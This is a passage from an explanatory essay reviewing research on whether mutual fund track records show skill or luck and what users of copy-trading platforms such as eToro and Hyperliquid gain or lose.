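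Even the unadjusted persistence may no longer exist. With two more years of data, Carhart and colleagues still found a gap of 0.63 percentage points a month between the returns of the previous year's best and worst tenths of funds. But when James Choi and Kevin Zhao repeated the 1997 test on more recent years, the persistence disappeared (*Carhart (1997) Mutual Fund Performance Persistence Disappears Out of Sample*, 2021). Morningstar's more recent test of global funds also found little benefit from choosing funds by past performance.

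A manager can have skill that never shows up in savers' returns, so weak persistence doesn't prove that every good record was luck. Some researchers therefore compare the actual spread of fund performance with thousands of simulated histories in which no fund has any skill. Harvey and Liu found in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns* that one leading version of this method can miss funds that outperform by a wide margin, and that another too often detects skill when no fund has any.

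### Staying in the top half every year

The most detailed recent figures come from an annual scorecard by S&P Dow Jones Indices. The company earns fees by licensing its indices, including to index funds that compete with active managers, so it benefits commercially from evidence against active managers. However, the scorecard's data include funds that no longer exist, and the company publishes the full tables, so readers can check its conclusions.

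In the year-end 2025 edition of *U.S. Persistence Scorecard*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues took the funds whose returns were in the top half of their category in 2021 and counted how many stayed there every year. The first row of the table shows what coin tosses would produce.

| Funds in the top half in 2021 | Still there in 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 6.25% |
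| Large companies (334 funds) | 58.7% | 6.9% | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Medium-sized companies (122) | 83.6% | 20.5% | 10.7% | 8.2% |
| Small companies (246) | 77.6% | 36.6% | 13.4% | 9.8% |
| Companies of all sizes (244) | 61.1% | 15.6% | 11.1% | 6.6% |
| All domestic share funds (1,010) | 66.4% | 18.3% | 10.4% | 7.9% |

Ganti and colleagues lead with the large-company funds, and treat a result below 6.25 per cent as evidence that outperformance tends to be luck. This evidence is weak because fifteen funds stayed in the top half, compared with about 21 expected from coin tosses, and a shortfall of that size would happen by chance roughly one time in ten. In every other row, more funds kept their place than would be expected by chance.

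The test also counts only perfect streaks, which makes it so strict that it can barely distinguish modest skill from none. In the earlier example of a thousand agents, the most skilled agent has about a 74 per cent chance of finishing in the top half in any one year, and so only a 30 per cent chance of doing it four years running. If the whole group went through the S&P test, about 7.8 per cent of those who started in the top half would stay there for four more years. That is only 1.6 points more than pure chance would produce, even though the agents really do differ in skill. It is also almost exactly the figure for all domestic funds.

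None of the 505 domestic funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there every year through 2025. If rankings were random each year, about two would be expected to.

A shorter test that started in 2023 gives a very different result. Of the 173 large-company funds in the top quarter that year, 76 per cent were there again in 2024, and 29 per cent were there in both 2024 and 2025, compared with the 6.25 per cent expected by chance. Of the funds in the top half in 2023, 49 per cent stayed there for both years, about twice what chance predicts. This doesn't prove skill, because the same test of top-quarter funds gave 0 per cent in the previous year's edition, and managers as a group can't have gone from having no skill to having plenty in a year.

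### When a whole style has a good year

In the large-company row, about 196 of the original 334 funds were still in the top half after 2022, but only 23 were after 2023. If each fund's luck were independent, about half of the 196, or 98, would have remained. The sudden drop suggests that funds that invest in similar ways share their luck. They leave the top half together when the market starts to favor a different approach. If the market keeps favoring theirs, as it apparently did between 2023 and 2024, they stay there together and all look skilled.

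The problem persists over longer periods. Ganti and colleagues also ranked funds by their returns over the five years to the end of 2020 and again over the five years to the end of 2025. The table shows what happened to the best and worst quarters of funds in the first ranking. Its last column gives the proportion of all the original funds that ended in the best quarter, which is well below 25 per cent because many funds had closed, merged or changed style.

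| Category | Best quarter, best again | Best quarter, then worst | Worst quarter, then best | Worst quarter, worst again | All funds, ended best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All domestic share funds | 12% | 31% | 12% | 5% | 14% |
| Large companies | 14% | 17% | 6% | 20% | 16% |
| Small companies | 3% | 58% | 31% | 0% | 16% |
| High-yield bonds | 47% | 8% | 24% | 29% | 21% |

Among all domestic share funds, those in the best quarter were no more likely than those in the worst to finish in the top quarter over the next five years, and about six times as likely to finish in the bottom quarter. The reversal was extreme among small-company funds, where more than half of the best quarter fell to the worst and none of the 113 funds in the worst quarter stayed there. Independent luck would almost never produce this result, and lasting differences in skill would tend to keep funds in the same quarter.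 The most likely explanation is that one style of investing did well until 2020 and badly afterwards.

A five-year record may therefore contain much less information than it seems to. Luck with individual stocks averages out over five years, but an investment style can stay in favour for most of that time. Comparing a fund with others of the same style would help, but the scorecard's categories do this only roughly, since they divide share funds by the size of the companies they buy.

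Domestic funds showed almost no persistence in performance. Of those in the top half for the first five years, 30 per cent were in the top half for the second five, compared with 29 per cent of those that started in the bottom half. Ganti and colleagues overstate their case when they say that half of the winners should repeat if results are random, because more than a third of the winners had closed, merged or changed style and so could not appear in either half. The fair benchmark for the winners is therefore the 29 per cent.

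The tables also don't show that second-tier funds are reliably better to copy. Over the two five-year periods, ending in 2020 and 2025, domestic funds from the second-best quarter reached the top quarter most often (21 per cent), as Denrell and Liu's advice might suggest. But over two three-year periods, ending in 2022 and 2025, funds from the worst quarter did so most often (25 per cent) and funds from the best quarter least often (14 per cent). Among large-company funds, 49 per cent of those in the worst quarter moved to the best between the three-year periods, compared with 6 per cent between the five-year periods.

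### Closures and bond funds

Poor records do predict that a fund is more likely to merge or close. About 23 per cent of domestic share funds in the worst quarter did so during the next five years, compared with 10 per cent of those in the best quarter. The scorecard presents this as persistence at the bottom, though most of the worst funds that stayed in business moved up the ranking. Carhart's very bad funds don't stand out in these figures, perhaps because a quarter of all funds is too broad a group to isolate them or because many of them close within five years. The closures give savers a modest reason to avoid the lowest-ranked funds.

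The best evidence of repeated success in the scorecard comes from high-yield bond funds, which lend to companies with weak credit. Of the 38 funds in the top quarter, 18 (47 per cent) were there again five years later, compared with about eight expected by chance. The sample is small and this was the most persistent of the scorecard's categories, so selection probably explains some of the result. A fund that always lends to riskier companies than its rivals could also do well in both periods without special skill, if such lending paid off each time. But the gap is large enough that "all luck" is a poor description of these funds.

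Other bond funds showed less persistence over five years. Among those that buy intermediate-term bonds from sound borrowers, 29 per cent of the best quarter repeated, compared with 20 per cent of all the funds. But over the two three-year periods, 61 per cent of the top half stayed in the top half, while 27 per cent of the bottom half moved up. One possible reason is that safe bonds of similar length give similar returns, so fees, which change little from year to year, decide more of the ranking.

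For high-yield funds, the answer depends heavily on the test. Nearly half of the best funds repeated over five years, but only one of the 41 funds in the top quarter in 2021 stayed there every year through 2025.

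## Can skill exist where records do not persist?

Good fund records do little to predict later ones, but the managers behind them may still be skilled if the savers who study the records change what the managers can earn. Many researchers have instead concluded that these managers were lucky. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) presents a model in which managers differ widely in skill and savers judge them sensibly, yet records do not persist at all.

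### How savers' money removes persistence

In the model, a manager's skill is the average amount by which the first dollar invested would beat an index fund of equal risk, before costs. Nobody knows this figure, not even the manager, so everyone estimates it from past returns. Costs rise with the size of the fund, because a manager with more money runs short of good ideas and places bigger orders, which move prices against the fund. Savers can therefore expect

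excess return = estimated skill − cost of size − fee

They put money into any fund where this is positive and take it out where it is negative. Each fund grows or shrinks until the expected excess return is zero. After every year, savers revise their estimate:

new estimate = old estimate + weight × (fund's return − index fund's return)

For a new fund, the weight is the reliability of a one-year record. Berk and Green's figures for the American industry are a standard deviation of 6 percentage points for skill and 20 for luck, which makes the weight about one twelfth.

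Suppose every $100 million in a fund adds one point to its costs, and the fee is one point. Two new managers each have an estimated skill of 3 points, so each fund attracts $200 million. In the first year, one fund beats the index fund by 12 points and the other trails it by 12.

| After the first year | Fund that won | Fund that lost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated skill (points) | 4 | 2 |
| Size once savers have moved their money | $300 million | $100 million |
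| Cost of size (points) | 3 | 1 |
| Fee (points) | 1 | 1 |
| Expected excess return for savers (points) | 0 | 0 |
| Annual fees | $3 million | $1 million |

The winner is probably more skilled, by an expected 2 points, but its manager collects the benefit in fees and its savers can expect no extra return. If savers had left their money where it was, the winner would have been expected to beat the index fund by one point the next year and the loser to trail it by one, so the records would have persisted. Savers who joined the winner before its good year do no better from then on than those who joined after it, because everyone in a fund earns the same return.

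In the full model, a manager doesn't have to invest all the money actively. At $300 million, the winning fund earns one point before fees, or $3 million. If the manager invested only $200 million actively and kept the rest in an index fund, the active part could earn 2 points, or $4 million. The fund can then grow to $400 million before the one-point fee uses up the gain. Its size now rises with the square of estimated skill, so good results bring in money even faster.

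Berk and Green chose values for skill that roughly reproduced how long real funds survive and how strongly money follows returns. With those values, the average manager was 6.5 points ahead on the first dollar, and about 80 per cent could beat a fee of 1.5 points on at least that dollar. These figures depend on the assumption that savers respond rationally, but savers who chased returns for worse reasons might produce similar flows. In *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, Farnsworth (2025) also identifies an error in how their model treats changes in fund size caused by investment returns, and proposes a different model.

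If records don't persist because savers move their money, they should persist where savers fail to move it. Berk and Tonks (2007) found some direct evidence of this in *Return Persistence and Fund Flows in the Worst Performing Mutual Funds*. Poor records persisted among funds that had done badly two years in a row, whose remaining investors were unwilling to leave. That may explain why the very worst funds were the main exception in Carhart's data.

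The evidence that size hurts an individual fund is weaker. Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor, in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, found no statistically significant effect once they used methods that avoid known biases. They did find strong evidence that every fund does worse as the industry grows. They also concluded that managers had become more skilled over time but did not beat the market by more, because the industry had grown too. A saver who finds a small, undiscovered fund may therefore still earn less as others put money into its rivals.

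### Which advantages copying uses up

Copying a method can destroy its advantage when the opportunities it exploits are limited. An underpriced share stops being a bargain once enough people buy it, and a rich fishing ground yields less to each boat as more boats arrive. In the earlier equation for a population of imitators, a method spreads while its payoff is above average. If the payoff falls as more people use the method, it stops spreading once the payoff is only average. Late copiers then gain nothing from it, and because users and non-users have equally good records, an observer could wrongly conclude that the method had never helped the early copiers either.

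Other methods work equally well for any number of users. Handwashing does not become less effective for one surgeon when another adopts it, and a sound way of testing code stays just as useful when more software agents copy it. Schlag's model describes this kind of setting because its payoffs are fixed. Here a lack of persistence is much stronger evidence that there was little skill to begin with, since crowding could not have made a skilled agent's method less effective.

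Contests fall in between. If all job applicants learn the same good interview technique, they may all interview better, but none gains an edge. A learner can usually tell these cases apart by asking what would happen to the payoff if ten times as many people did the same thing.

### Measuring skill in dollars

If successful managers end up with larger funds instead of higher returns, a percentage return is a poor measure of their skill. Berk and van Binsbergen (2014), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, proposed measuring it in money:

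value added = size of fund × (return before fees − return of comparable index funds)

Their example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, the fund beat its benchmark by 2 per cent a month on about $40 million, adding less than $1 million a month. In his last five, it beat the benchmark by only 0.2 per cent a month, but its assets grew to over $10 billion, so it added more than $20 million a month. Judged by percentage return, his skill seems to have declined, but the value he added each month grew more than twentyfold.

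Berk and van Binsbergen calculated value added for 5,974 funds between 1977 and 2011, using a mix of Vanguard index funds as the benchmark for each. The average fund added $3.2 million a year, in 2000 dollars, when they gave longer-lived funds more weight. But the median fund lost $20,000 a month and only 43 per cent of funds had positive value added, so a minority of large, successful funds produced the positive average. *Skill, Scale, and Value Creation in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Gagliardini, Scaillet and Barras, 2022) later corrected such estimates for bias and found positive value added for most funds.

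To test for persistence, Berk and van Binsbergen ranked funds by the strength of the evidence that their past value added was positive, then followed them for three to ten years. The top tenth of funds beat the bottom tenth in 54 to 62 per cent of months, depending on the period, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The top tenth added an average of $1.1 million to $3.4 million a month. A fund's current fee income predicted its later value added at least as well as its past value added did, which suggests that savers had already recognised many of the better managers.

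The claim that these differences last for ten years needs some care. The ten-year test pools all the months from a year and a half after the ranking onwards, so it cannot show how much of the gap was left by the tenth year. The measure also includes the benefit of spreading savers' money over many shares, which an index fund provides too. A large fund that copied an index would have positive value added every year because of its size. This service accounted for about 40 per cent of the average fund's value added. The top tenth beat the bottom tenth significantly more often than chance would predict, at the 5 per cent level, over six of the eight periods with this service included and over four with it removed.

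How well savers in active funds appear to do also depends on the benchmark. They earned almost exactly what they could have earned in Vanguard's funds, as Berk and Green's model predicts. In *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010), Fama and French compared funds that held mainly American shares with theoretical portfolios of similar shares. They found that savers as a group earned 0.8 to 1 percentage points a year less than those portfolios, which they regard as evidence against the model. Berk and van Binsbergen object that savers could not have bought the portfolios for much of the period, and that the portfolios' returns ignore trading costs.

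Fama and French also argue that active investors as a group cannot beat the market before costs, because together they hold the market, so one investor's gain is another's loss. This is correct, but mutual funds are only some of them. Berk and van Binsbergen point out that funds could gain at the expense of individuals who trade badly, or of index investors who have to trade when they enter or leave the market.

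### Comparing real records with pure luck

Another way to look for skill is to ask whether records differ by more than luck can explain. Fama and French did this with 3,156 funds and returns from 1984 to 2006:

1. They estimated each fund's alpha, after adjusting for the kinds of stocks it held, and divided it by its margin of error to get a score.
2. They subtracted each fund's alpha from its monthly returns. The adjusted returns kept their ups and downs but had a true alpha of zero.
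3. They drew 273 months at random from the 273 in the data, allowing repeats, and used the same months for every fund.
4. They calculated new scores from the adjusted returns and ranked them.
5. They repeated the last two steps 10,000 times.

Statisticians call this resampling a bootstrap. The table compares the average simulated scores with the real ones.

| Position in the ranking | Score with luck only | Real score after fund expenses | Real score before fund expenses |
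|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −1.71 | −2.84 | −2.19 |
| Median | −0.01 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| 90th percentile | 1.30 | 1.01 | 1.59 |
| 95th percentile | 1.68 | 1.54 | 2.04 |
| 99th percentile | 2.45 | 2.47 | 3.03 |

Before expenses, the best funds did better than luck alone would produce and the worst did worse, so some managers were skilled and others hurt their funds' returns. After expenses, only the top 3 per cent or so scored as well as simulated funds at the same rank. Funds around the 90th percentile had beaten their benchmarks by more than 3.3 points a year over their time in the data. Yet the fund at that rank scored higher in about nine in ten simulations, even though no simulated manager had enough skill to do more than cover costs.

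Drawing the same months for every fund preserves the luck that funds share. Blake, Caulfield and colleagues (2017) compared this approach with one that does not preserve shared luck, using British share funds. When they preserved it, the range of results that luck could explain was wider, and no manager did better than that range even before fees. With the other approach, 5 per cent did. However, Fama and French's method may find too little skill. Harvey and Liu criticised it for missing funds that outperform by a wide margin.

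Fama and French then added different amounts of true skill to the simulations to see which best reproduced the real scores before expenses. A standard deviation of about 1.25 points a year fitted best, and values far outside 0.75 to 1.75 fitted badly.

### Counting true and false winners

Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tried to count the skilled managers. They divided funds into those that more than cover their costs ("skilled"), those that just cover them ("zero-alpha") and those that fail to ("unskilled"). A zero-alpha manager may therefore be good at choosing stocks but charge investors as much as that skill earns.

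In a hypothetical group of 2,000 funds, 1,500 are zero-alpha, 460 are unskilled and 40 are skilled. A researcher looks for funds with significantly positive alpha, using a test that 5 per cent of zero-alpha funds pass by luck and 91 per cent of skilled funds pass on merit. Unskilled funds have a negligible chance of passing. About 75 zero-alpha funds and 36 skilled ones pass, so two thirds of the 111 apparent winners are false discoveries. A stricter test, which 2.5 per cent of zero-alpha funds and 85 per cent of skilled ones pass, leaves about 38 zero-alpha funds and 34 skilled ones, so a fund that passes still has only a roughly even chance of being skilled.

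A researcher with real data has to estimate the number of zero-alpha funds, which is 1,500 in this example. Each fund has a p-value, the probability of a result at least as far from zero if its true alpha were zero. The p-values of zero-alpha funds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while those of clearly good or bad funds cluster near 0, so nearly all the funds with p-values above 0.6 should be zero-alpha. That interval covers 40 per cent of the range, so if it contains 600 funds, the total number of zero-alpha funds is about 600/0.4, or 1,500. The researcher then subtracts the expected number of lucky winners, 5 per cent of that total, from the number of funds that passed.

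Barras and colleagues applied this method to 2,076 American equity funds from 1975 to 2006. They classified 75.4 per cent as zero-alpha, 24.0 per cent as unskilled and only 0.6 per cent as skilled, which they could not distinguish from zero. Before expenses, 9.6 per cent were skilled, so fees absorbed most of what the good managers produced. In early 1990, 14.4 per cent of funds had been skilled after expenses.

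They also used the method to estimate that, among the funds with the largest inflows, 18 per cent were skilled over the five years up to the inflow and 2.4 per cent over the next five. Berk and Green's model predicts a fall of this kind, but regression to the mean probably explains part of it. Savers put money into funds with good records, so these funds include more than the usual share of lucky ones, and the method corrects only for the usual share.

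The method used to estimate the share of zero-alpha funds can also miss funds whose true alpha is not zero. Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tested it on simulated funds and found that it misclassified 65 per cent of those with true alphas of plus or minus 2 per cent as zero-alpha. Returns are so noisy that the estimated alphas of such funds are often close to zero. If a fund's true alpha is 2 points and the standard error of its estimate is also 2 points, its p-value has about a 25 per cent chance of being above 0.6, compared with 40 per cent for a true zero-alpha fund. The method divides the first figure by the second, so it would count about 63 per cent of these funds as zero-alpha.

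In a reply, Scaillet, Barras and Wermers (2019) repeated the simulations under other assumptions that they considered reasonable and found a considerably smaller bias. The results improved dramatically when they extended the data to 2018, as one would expect, because longer records are less noisy. In a summary, the Robert H. Smith School of Business, where Wermers works, still advises care in applying the method, especially to small samples. The criticism makes the 75 per cent figure for zero-alpha funds doubtful, and some of the funds wrongly counted as zero-alpha may be good ones. In a separate study, Harvey and Liu (2020) also concluded that the methods then in use lacked the power to detect managers who outperform.

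Newer work has concentrated on limiting the errors that come from picking the best performers among many funds. *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (2025) examined 371 bond funds and found five with significantly positive alphas. The test was demanding, so five is not an estimate of how many managers are skilled. According to the paper, selection has probably also inflated the estimated alphas of those five funds. *Optimal Radial Weighting for Robust Mutual Fund Selection* (2026) likewise aims to limit the expected share of chosen funds whose true alpha is zero or negative.

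### Knowing that skill exists without knowing who has it

Skill is easier to detect in a group of managers than in one manager, as Fama and French's figures show. The typical standard error of a fund's alpha was about 3.4 points a year, and true skill had a standard deviation of about 1.25 points. The estimated alphas would therefore have a standard deviation of 3.4 points from luck alone and 3.62 from luck and skill together. With 3,156 independent funds, the standard error of that standard deviation is only about 0.04 points, so a researcher could easily detect the difference. Real funds share some of their luck, which makes the comparison harder, but thousands of records still provide a lot of evidence about the group.

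Someone choosing a single fund has only one record to judge it by, and that record's reliability is about 0.12. Even a fund that has beaten the average by 7.2 points a year for its entire life has nearly a one in four chance of below-average skill.

Spreading money over several promising funds reduces the risk from picking a bad one. Barras and colleagues tested a version of this on data from 1980 to 2006. They chose a group of top funds each January and were more selective when they estimated that luck was producing more of the winners. The group beat its benchmark by 1.45 percentage points a year. Skilled funds had almost disappeared by the end of that period, so a saver today should probably expect less. Fama and French were less hopeful even about the past, estimating that the top 3 per cent of funds in their data had a true alpha of about zero after expenses, because the lucky bad funds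 among them cancelled out the good ones.

What a learner should do also depends on whether copying a manager means investing with them or learning from them. A saver who buys into a skilled manager's fund may gain nothing, because they compete with everyone else who has noticed the manager. If Berk and van Binsbergen are right, a young analyst looking for someone to learn from could reasonably start with the managers who earn the most in total fees, even though savers in their funds earn no more than savers in other funds.

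## What people copy on trading platforms

Copy-trading platforms are online brokers combined with social networks. Their software automatically repeats another person's trades, so users don't have to work out what that person does, as an analyst learning from a fund manager would. Users choose from thousands of traders, who are usually ranked.

### How copying works

*Copy Trading* (Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer, 2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which a user, the copier, sets aside money to follow another trader, the leader. When the leader puts 1 per cent of their portfolio into a trade, the platform immediately puts 1 per cent of the copier's allocation into the same trade. The copier can stop at any time, and the platform then closes the copied positions at the market price. Mutual funds have to follow rules on how they invest, but the researchers found no such limits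 on leaders.

Users can rank traders by measures such as last month's return or the percentage of profitable trades. Some platforms add a risk score that reflects borrowing, volatility and diversification.

Copiers concentrate on very few traders. In May 2018 the researchers collected public data from four platforms. The largest, eToro, ranked 193,701 traders, of whom only 2,417 had any copiers. The most-copied 5 per cent of those 2,417 accounted for 92.8 per cent of all copying relationships, while nearly 60 per cent had a single copier. On ZuluTrade, the least concentrated of the four platforms, the most-copied 5 per cent accounted for 61.1 per cent.

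The percentage of profitable trades is an especially poor guide. Suppose a price is equally likely to rise or fall by one point at each step, and a trader always sells after gaining 1 point or losing 10. On average, ten trades in eleven will make a profit, although the average gain is zero. If the ranking counts only closed trades, a trader who never closes a losing one will have a perfect score. In *Prospect Theory for Online Financial Trading*, Liu, Nacher and colleagues (2014) found many real traders who won often but lost money overall because their losses were much larger than their gains.

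Most platforms pay leaders. In 2018 ZuluTrade paid them a commission on the volume their copiers traded, and eToro paid them up to 2 per cent a year of the money copying them. *Online Imitative Trading Practices* (2025), from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), a global body of market regulators, lists pay by volume as a possible conflict of interest, since it rewards leaders for trading often while their copiers pay the transaction costs. Pay by assets rewards leaders for whatever attracts copiers. The copying app Autopilot advises leaders on its recruitment page to "draw investors in with skill or story".

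### Ranking traders who differ only in luck and risk

Researchers can't easily tell whether the top-ranked traders on a real platform are skilled. Apesteguia and colleagues therefore built an artificial market in which nobody could be better than anyone else at predicting prices. In 2017 they recruited 176 people from a student pool in Heidelberg. Each participant chose one of four assets, all priced at 100, and decided in each of up to 40 periods whether to hold it or sell. The instructions gave the exact odds, and participants could simulate as many price histories as they wanted. The last two columns of the table follow from those odds.

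| Asset | Price change in each period | Chance of a crash within 40 periods | Average final price if held throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0% | 100 |
| B | +5% or −4% | 0% | 122 |
| C | +5.5% or −3%, with a 1% chance of a crash to 50 | 33% | 127 |
| D | +10% or −3%, with a 4% chance of a crash to 50 | 80% | 118 |

Someone who holds D to the end has an 80% chance of finishing with 50, and otherwise finishes with nearly 400 on average. D does worse on average than B or C but produces the biggest winners, like the volatile agents that top other rankings. Price movements were independent from one period to the next, so a high rank reflected only which asset someone had chosen, when they had sold it and how lucky they had been.

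To measure their appetite for risk, participants first chose one of four coin-toss lotteries. The safest paid either 7.20 or 8 euros, and the riskiest paid either 0.80 or 20.80 euros. The researchers designed the lotteries so that each choice predicted which asset a participant would choose. Only three of the 176 participants chose the riskiest lottery, which corresponded to asset D.

Everyone then made the asset decision twice, in two blocks. The second block differed between three groups:

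- In BASELINE, 80 people simply repeated the decision.
- In INFO, 48 people first saw a list of the BASELINE group's choices and profits from the first block. The highest earners came first, and each screen showed five people.
- In COPY, 48 people saw the same list and could press a button to copy anyone on it. A copier received whatever that person had earned in the second block, without knowing in advance what it was.

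In the second block, 32.5 per cent of the BASELINE group chose D, compared with 47.9 per cent of the INFO group, which saw the ranking. Seeing the ranking increased risk-taking, although it contained no information about the assets that wasn't already in the instructions. People who chose D after seeing the ranking also held it for longer, about 21 periods on average instead of 11, which raises the chance of a crash during that time from 36 to 58 per cent.

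In the COPY group, 17 people (35 per cent) copied someone. Fifteen of them copied one of the top five earners, and 12 copied the top earner. Fifteen of the 17 copied someone who had held D. Counting these 15, 65 per cent of the group chose D, either directly or by copying. About 29 per cent of the COPY group never looked beyond the first screen, so they saw none of the people who had done badly with D. Only 4 per cent of the INFO group stopped there.

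The most risk-averse participants were the most likely to copy. Those who chose a lottery one step safer were 33 per cent more likely to copy. This result is based on only 17 copiers, and it became weaker when the researchers controlled for other differences between participants.

The experiment is good evidence that rankings increase risk-taking, because it compares groups that differed only in what they saw. It is weaker evidence that rankings lead people to act against their own preferences. In the first block, before anyone had seen a ranking, 21.6 per cent of participants chose D, though their lottery choices implied that fewer than 2 per cent would. Either the lotteries or the asset choices must be a poor measure of how much risk these people wanted. Apesteguia and colleagues concluded in their 2018 abstract that copy trading reduces welfare, judged before outcomes are known. When they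 published the paper in *Management Science* (2020), they kept only the conclusion about excessive risk in the abstract.

The experiment also leaves out the main possible benefit of copying, access to someone else's skill. Apesteguia and colleagues expect the effect on risk to be even stronger outside the laboratory, where the role of luck is less obvious and people may believe the leaders have useful knowledge.

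The COPY group earned more on average than either of the others, but this doesn't show that copying the top performer works. The 12 people who copied the top earner had chosen someone who held the riskiest asset. Without their knowledge, that person unexpectedly switched to the moderate asset B in the second block and did well with it. IOSCO includes unannounced changes of strategy among the risks of real copy trading, where the change can as easily be towards more risk.

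Apesteguia and colleagues name Offerman and Schotter's *Imitation and Luck* (2009) as a forerunner. Its participants made production decisions and played a takeover game, both with a random element in the payoffs. Many imitated others even though this was not the best strategy, and imitating could lead them to take more risk. In an experiment by Kirchler and colleagues, cited in *The influence of upward social comparison on retail trading behaviour*, showing people the results of top investors increased risk-taking. IOSCO reports a study by Canada's Ontario Securities Commission on a simulated platform, in which participants who could copy a "high performing" user made 18 per cent more trades than a control group.

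By contrast, in an experimental market studied by Baghestanian, Gortner and van der Weele (2016), people who could observe other traders chose less risky portfolios. Apesteguia and colleagues suggest this may be because participants also learned about outcomes that could have happened but didn't, which drew attention to the safer portfolios. If so, the effect of a ranking depends partly on whether it shows people how a gamble could have ended.

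### What copiers earned

Early studies of real platforms were fairly favourable to copying. Using eToro data, Pan, Altshuler and Pentland (2012) found that the traders people followed were often, but not always, the most successful. Liu and colleagues analysed 28.5 million trades that 81,300 people made with real money on a currency and commodity platform between June 2010 and October 2012. About two thirds were "mirror" trades, in which an account automatically repeated everything a leader did. Mirror trades were the only type with a positive average return. When users copied one selected trade, they did worse on average than when they made their own decisions.

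A winning mirror trade gained about 0.18 per cent and a losing one lost about 0.9 per cent, so mirror trades had to win roughly 84 per cent of the time to break even. Only about 15 per cent of all the traders in the data made money overall.

*When Influence Misleads* (Joseph, Riedl and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less favourable result from data on 164,634 eToro traders from April to October 2013. The table gives average returns per trade in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

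| Traders and trades | Average return (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Traders who never mirrored anyone | +1.2 |
| Traders who mirrored others, all trades | −11.0 |
| Their own trades | −6.9 |
| Their mirrored trades | −61.2 |

The difference between the first two rows could be because poor traders are more likely to seek help. The last two rows are better evidence against copying because they compare two kinds of trade by the same group of users, who did much worse when they mirrored others.

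The two studies cover different periods and calculate averages differently. Liu and colleagues count each trade equally, while Joseph and colleagues first calculate an average for each trader. Suppose one copier makes 1,000 trades that gain 0.1 per cent each, and nine others make ten trades each that lose 0.6 per cent. The average trade makes money even though the average copier loses. The average copier's result is more relevant to someone deciding whether to copy.

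Leaders may also trade differently once they have copiers. Pelster and Hofmann (2018), again with eToro data, found that traders with copiers were more prone to the disposition effect, the habit of selling winners too early and holding losers too long. This habit raises the percentage of profitable trades without improving returns. A leader's record from before they became popular may also reflect somewhat different trading from what later copiers get.

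### When popularity is a good guide

Copiers also see how many people already follow each leader. The best case for using this information comes from Krafft, Zheng and colleagues (2016), in *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference*. In their model, a person first picks a leader to consider, with a probability equal to the leader's share of all copiers. The person then looks at the leader's recent result and is more likely to go ahead if it is good. The chance of choosing a leader is therefore proportional to

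share of copiers × η after a good result, or share of copiers × (1 − η) after a poor one

where η is a number above one half. Suppose η is 0.6, and one leader has 90 copiers and a poor recent result while another has 10 copiers and a good one. The weights are 90 × 0.4 = 36 and 10 × 0.6 = 6, so the popular leader still attracts 86 per cent of new choices.

This can be sensible if popularity summarises earlier evidence. Suppose exactly one leader is better than the rest and has good results with probability η, while everyone else's results are coin tosses. If each leader's share of copiers equals the probability that this leader is the best one, the formula is Bayes' rule and gives that probability updated for the latest result. When everybody chooses this way, the new shares match the updated probabilities and can be used in the next update. The crowd therefore learns from a long history without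 any individual having to remember it. Krafft and colleagues showed that the process approximates Thompson sampling, an effective machine learning method that chooses each option with the probability that it is the best.

They tested the model on a year of data from 57,455 eToro users. Popular traders gained many more copiers than unpopular ones after good results, as the formula implies, and the model predicted new copying decisions better than five alternatives. In a second year of data, a model that used popularity alone came closer to matching its performance than in the first.

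These tests show how people choose leaders, not whether the choices made money. The argument that the crowd chooses well depends on the proof and on simulations, which require popularity to stay well calibrated. The simulated groups did much worse when people departed even slightly from copying in proportion to popularity. A platform that features its most popular leaders on the front page could easily cause such a departure. eToro's performance figures also covered the previous 30 days, so a single lucky trade could influence new copiers for 30 days in a row, while the model treats each day's result as new evidence.

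The assumption that one leader stays better than the others is more doubtful still. Joseph and colleagues found that eToro traders' performance was uncorrelated over time. In the model of skill plus luck, that means a reliability close to zero, so popularity would mostly accumulate old luck. They found an average correlation of only 0.11 between a trader's popularity and recent performance, and concluded that users rely far too much on popularity. (Alex Pentland is a co-author of both papers.)

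Joseph and colleagues recommend that platforms emphasise performance instead. In their simulation, users earned more when they gave performance more weight. But the simulated traders have temporary runs of good and bad form, so their recent results predict their next ones for a while. If real traders have no such runs, ranking them by performance won't help users either. In the eToro data, users who often changed leaders did better than those who kept the same ones. That could mean that good form exists but soon fades, or that attentive users trade better.

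### Watching for signs of a collapse

A copier who can't trust past returns might watch how the leader trades and leave when the leader becomes reckless. Peng (2026), in *The Limits of Behavioral Early Warning for Copy-Trading Blow-Ups*, tested this approach on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange whose trading records are public. Peng started with all 37,895 accounts on the exchange's leaderboard and kept the 10,395 that had been worth at least $25,000 at some point before June 2025, including those that later failed.

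Over the next eleven months, about one in four of these accounts (2,621) collapsed, not counting collapses on days when the whole market fell. Peng defined a collapse as a fall of more than 70 per cent from the account's peak, with no substantial recovery within 30 days and trading losses explaining at least half of the fall. The last condition matters because 65 per cent of the apparent collapses were traders withdrawing their money.

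Peng had enough data on 2,477 of the collapsed accounts to compare when the trader's behaviour first clearly worsened with when the account first fell 10 per cent below its peak. Worse behaviour included much higher borrowing and fewer automatic orders to limit losses. Behaviour worsened first in only 216 accounts, or 9 per cent, and in 69 per cent it did not clearly worsen. Where both dates were available, behaviour typically worsened eight days after the fall in value.

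Peng also built a statistical detector and fixed its settings before testing it on new accounts. It raised a timely alarm for 2 per cent of the accounts that collapsed and a false alarm for 4 per cent of the stable ones, so an alarm was no evidence of danger. In most cases, a simple rule to stop copying after a set loss would have ended the copying at least as early.

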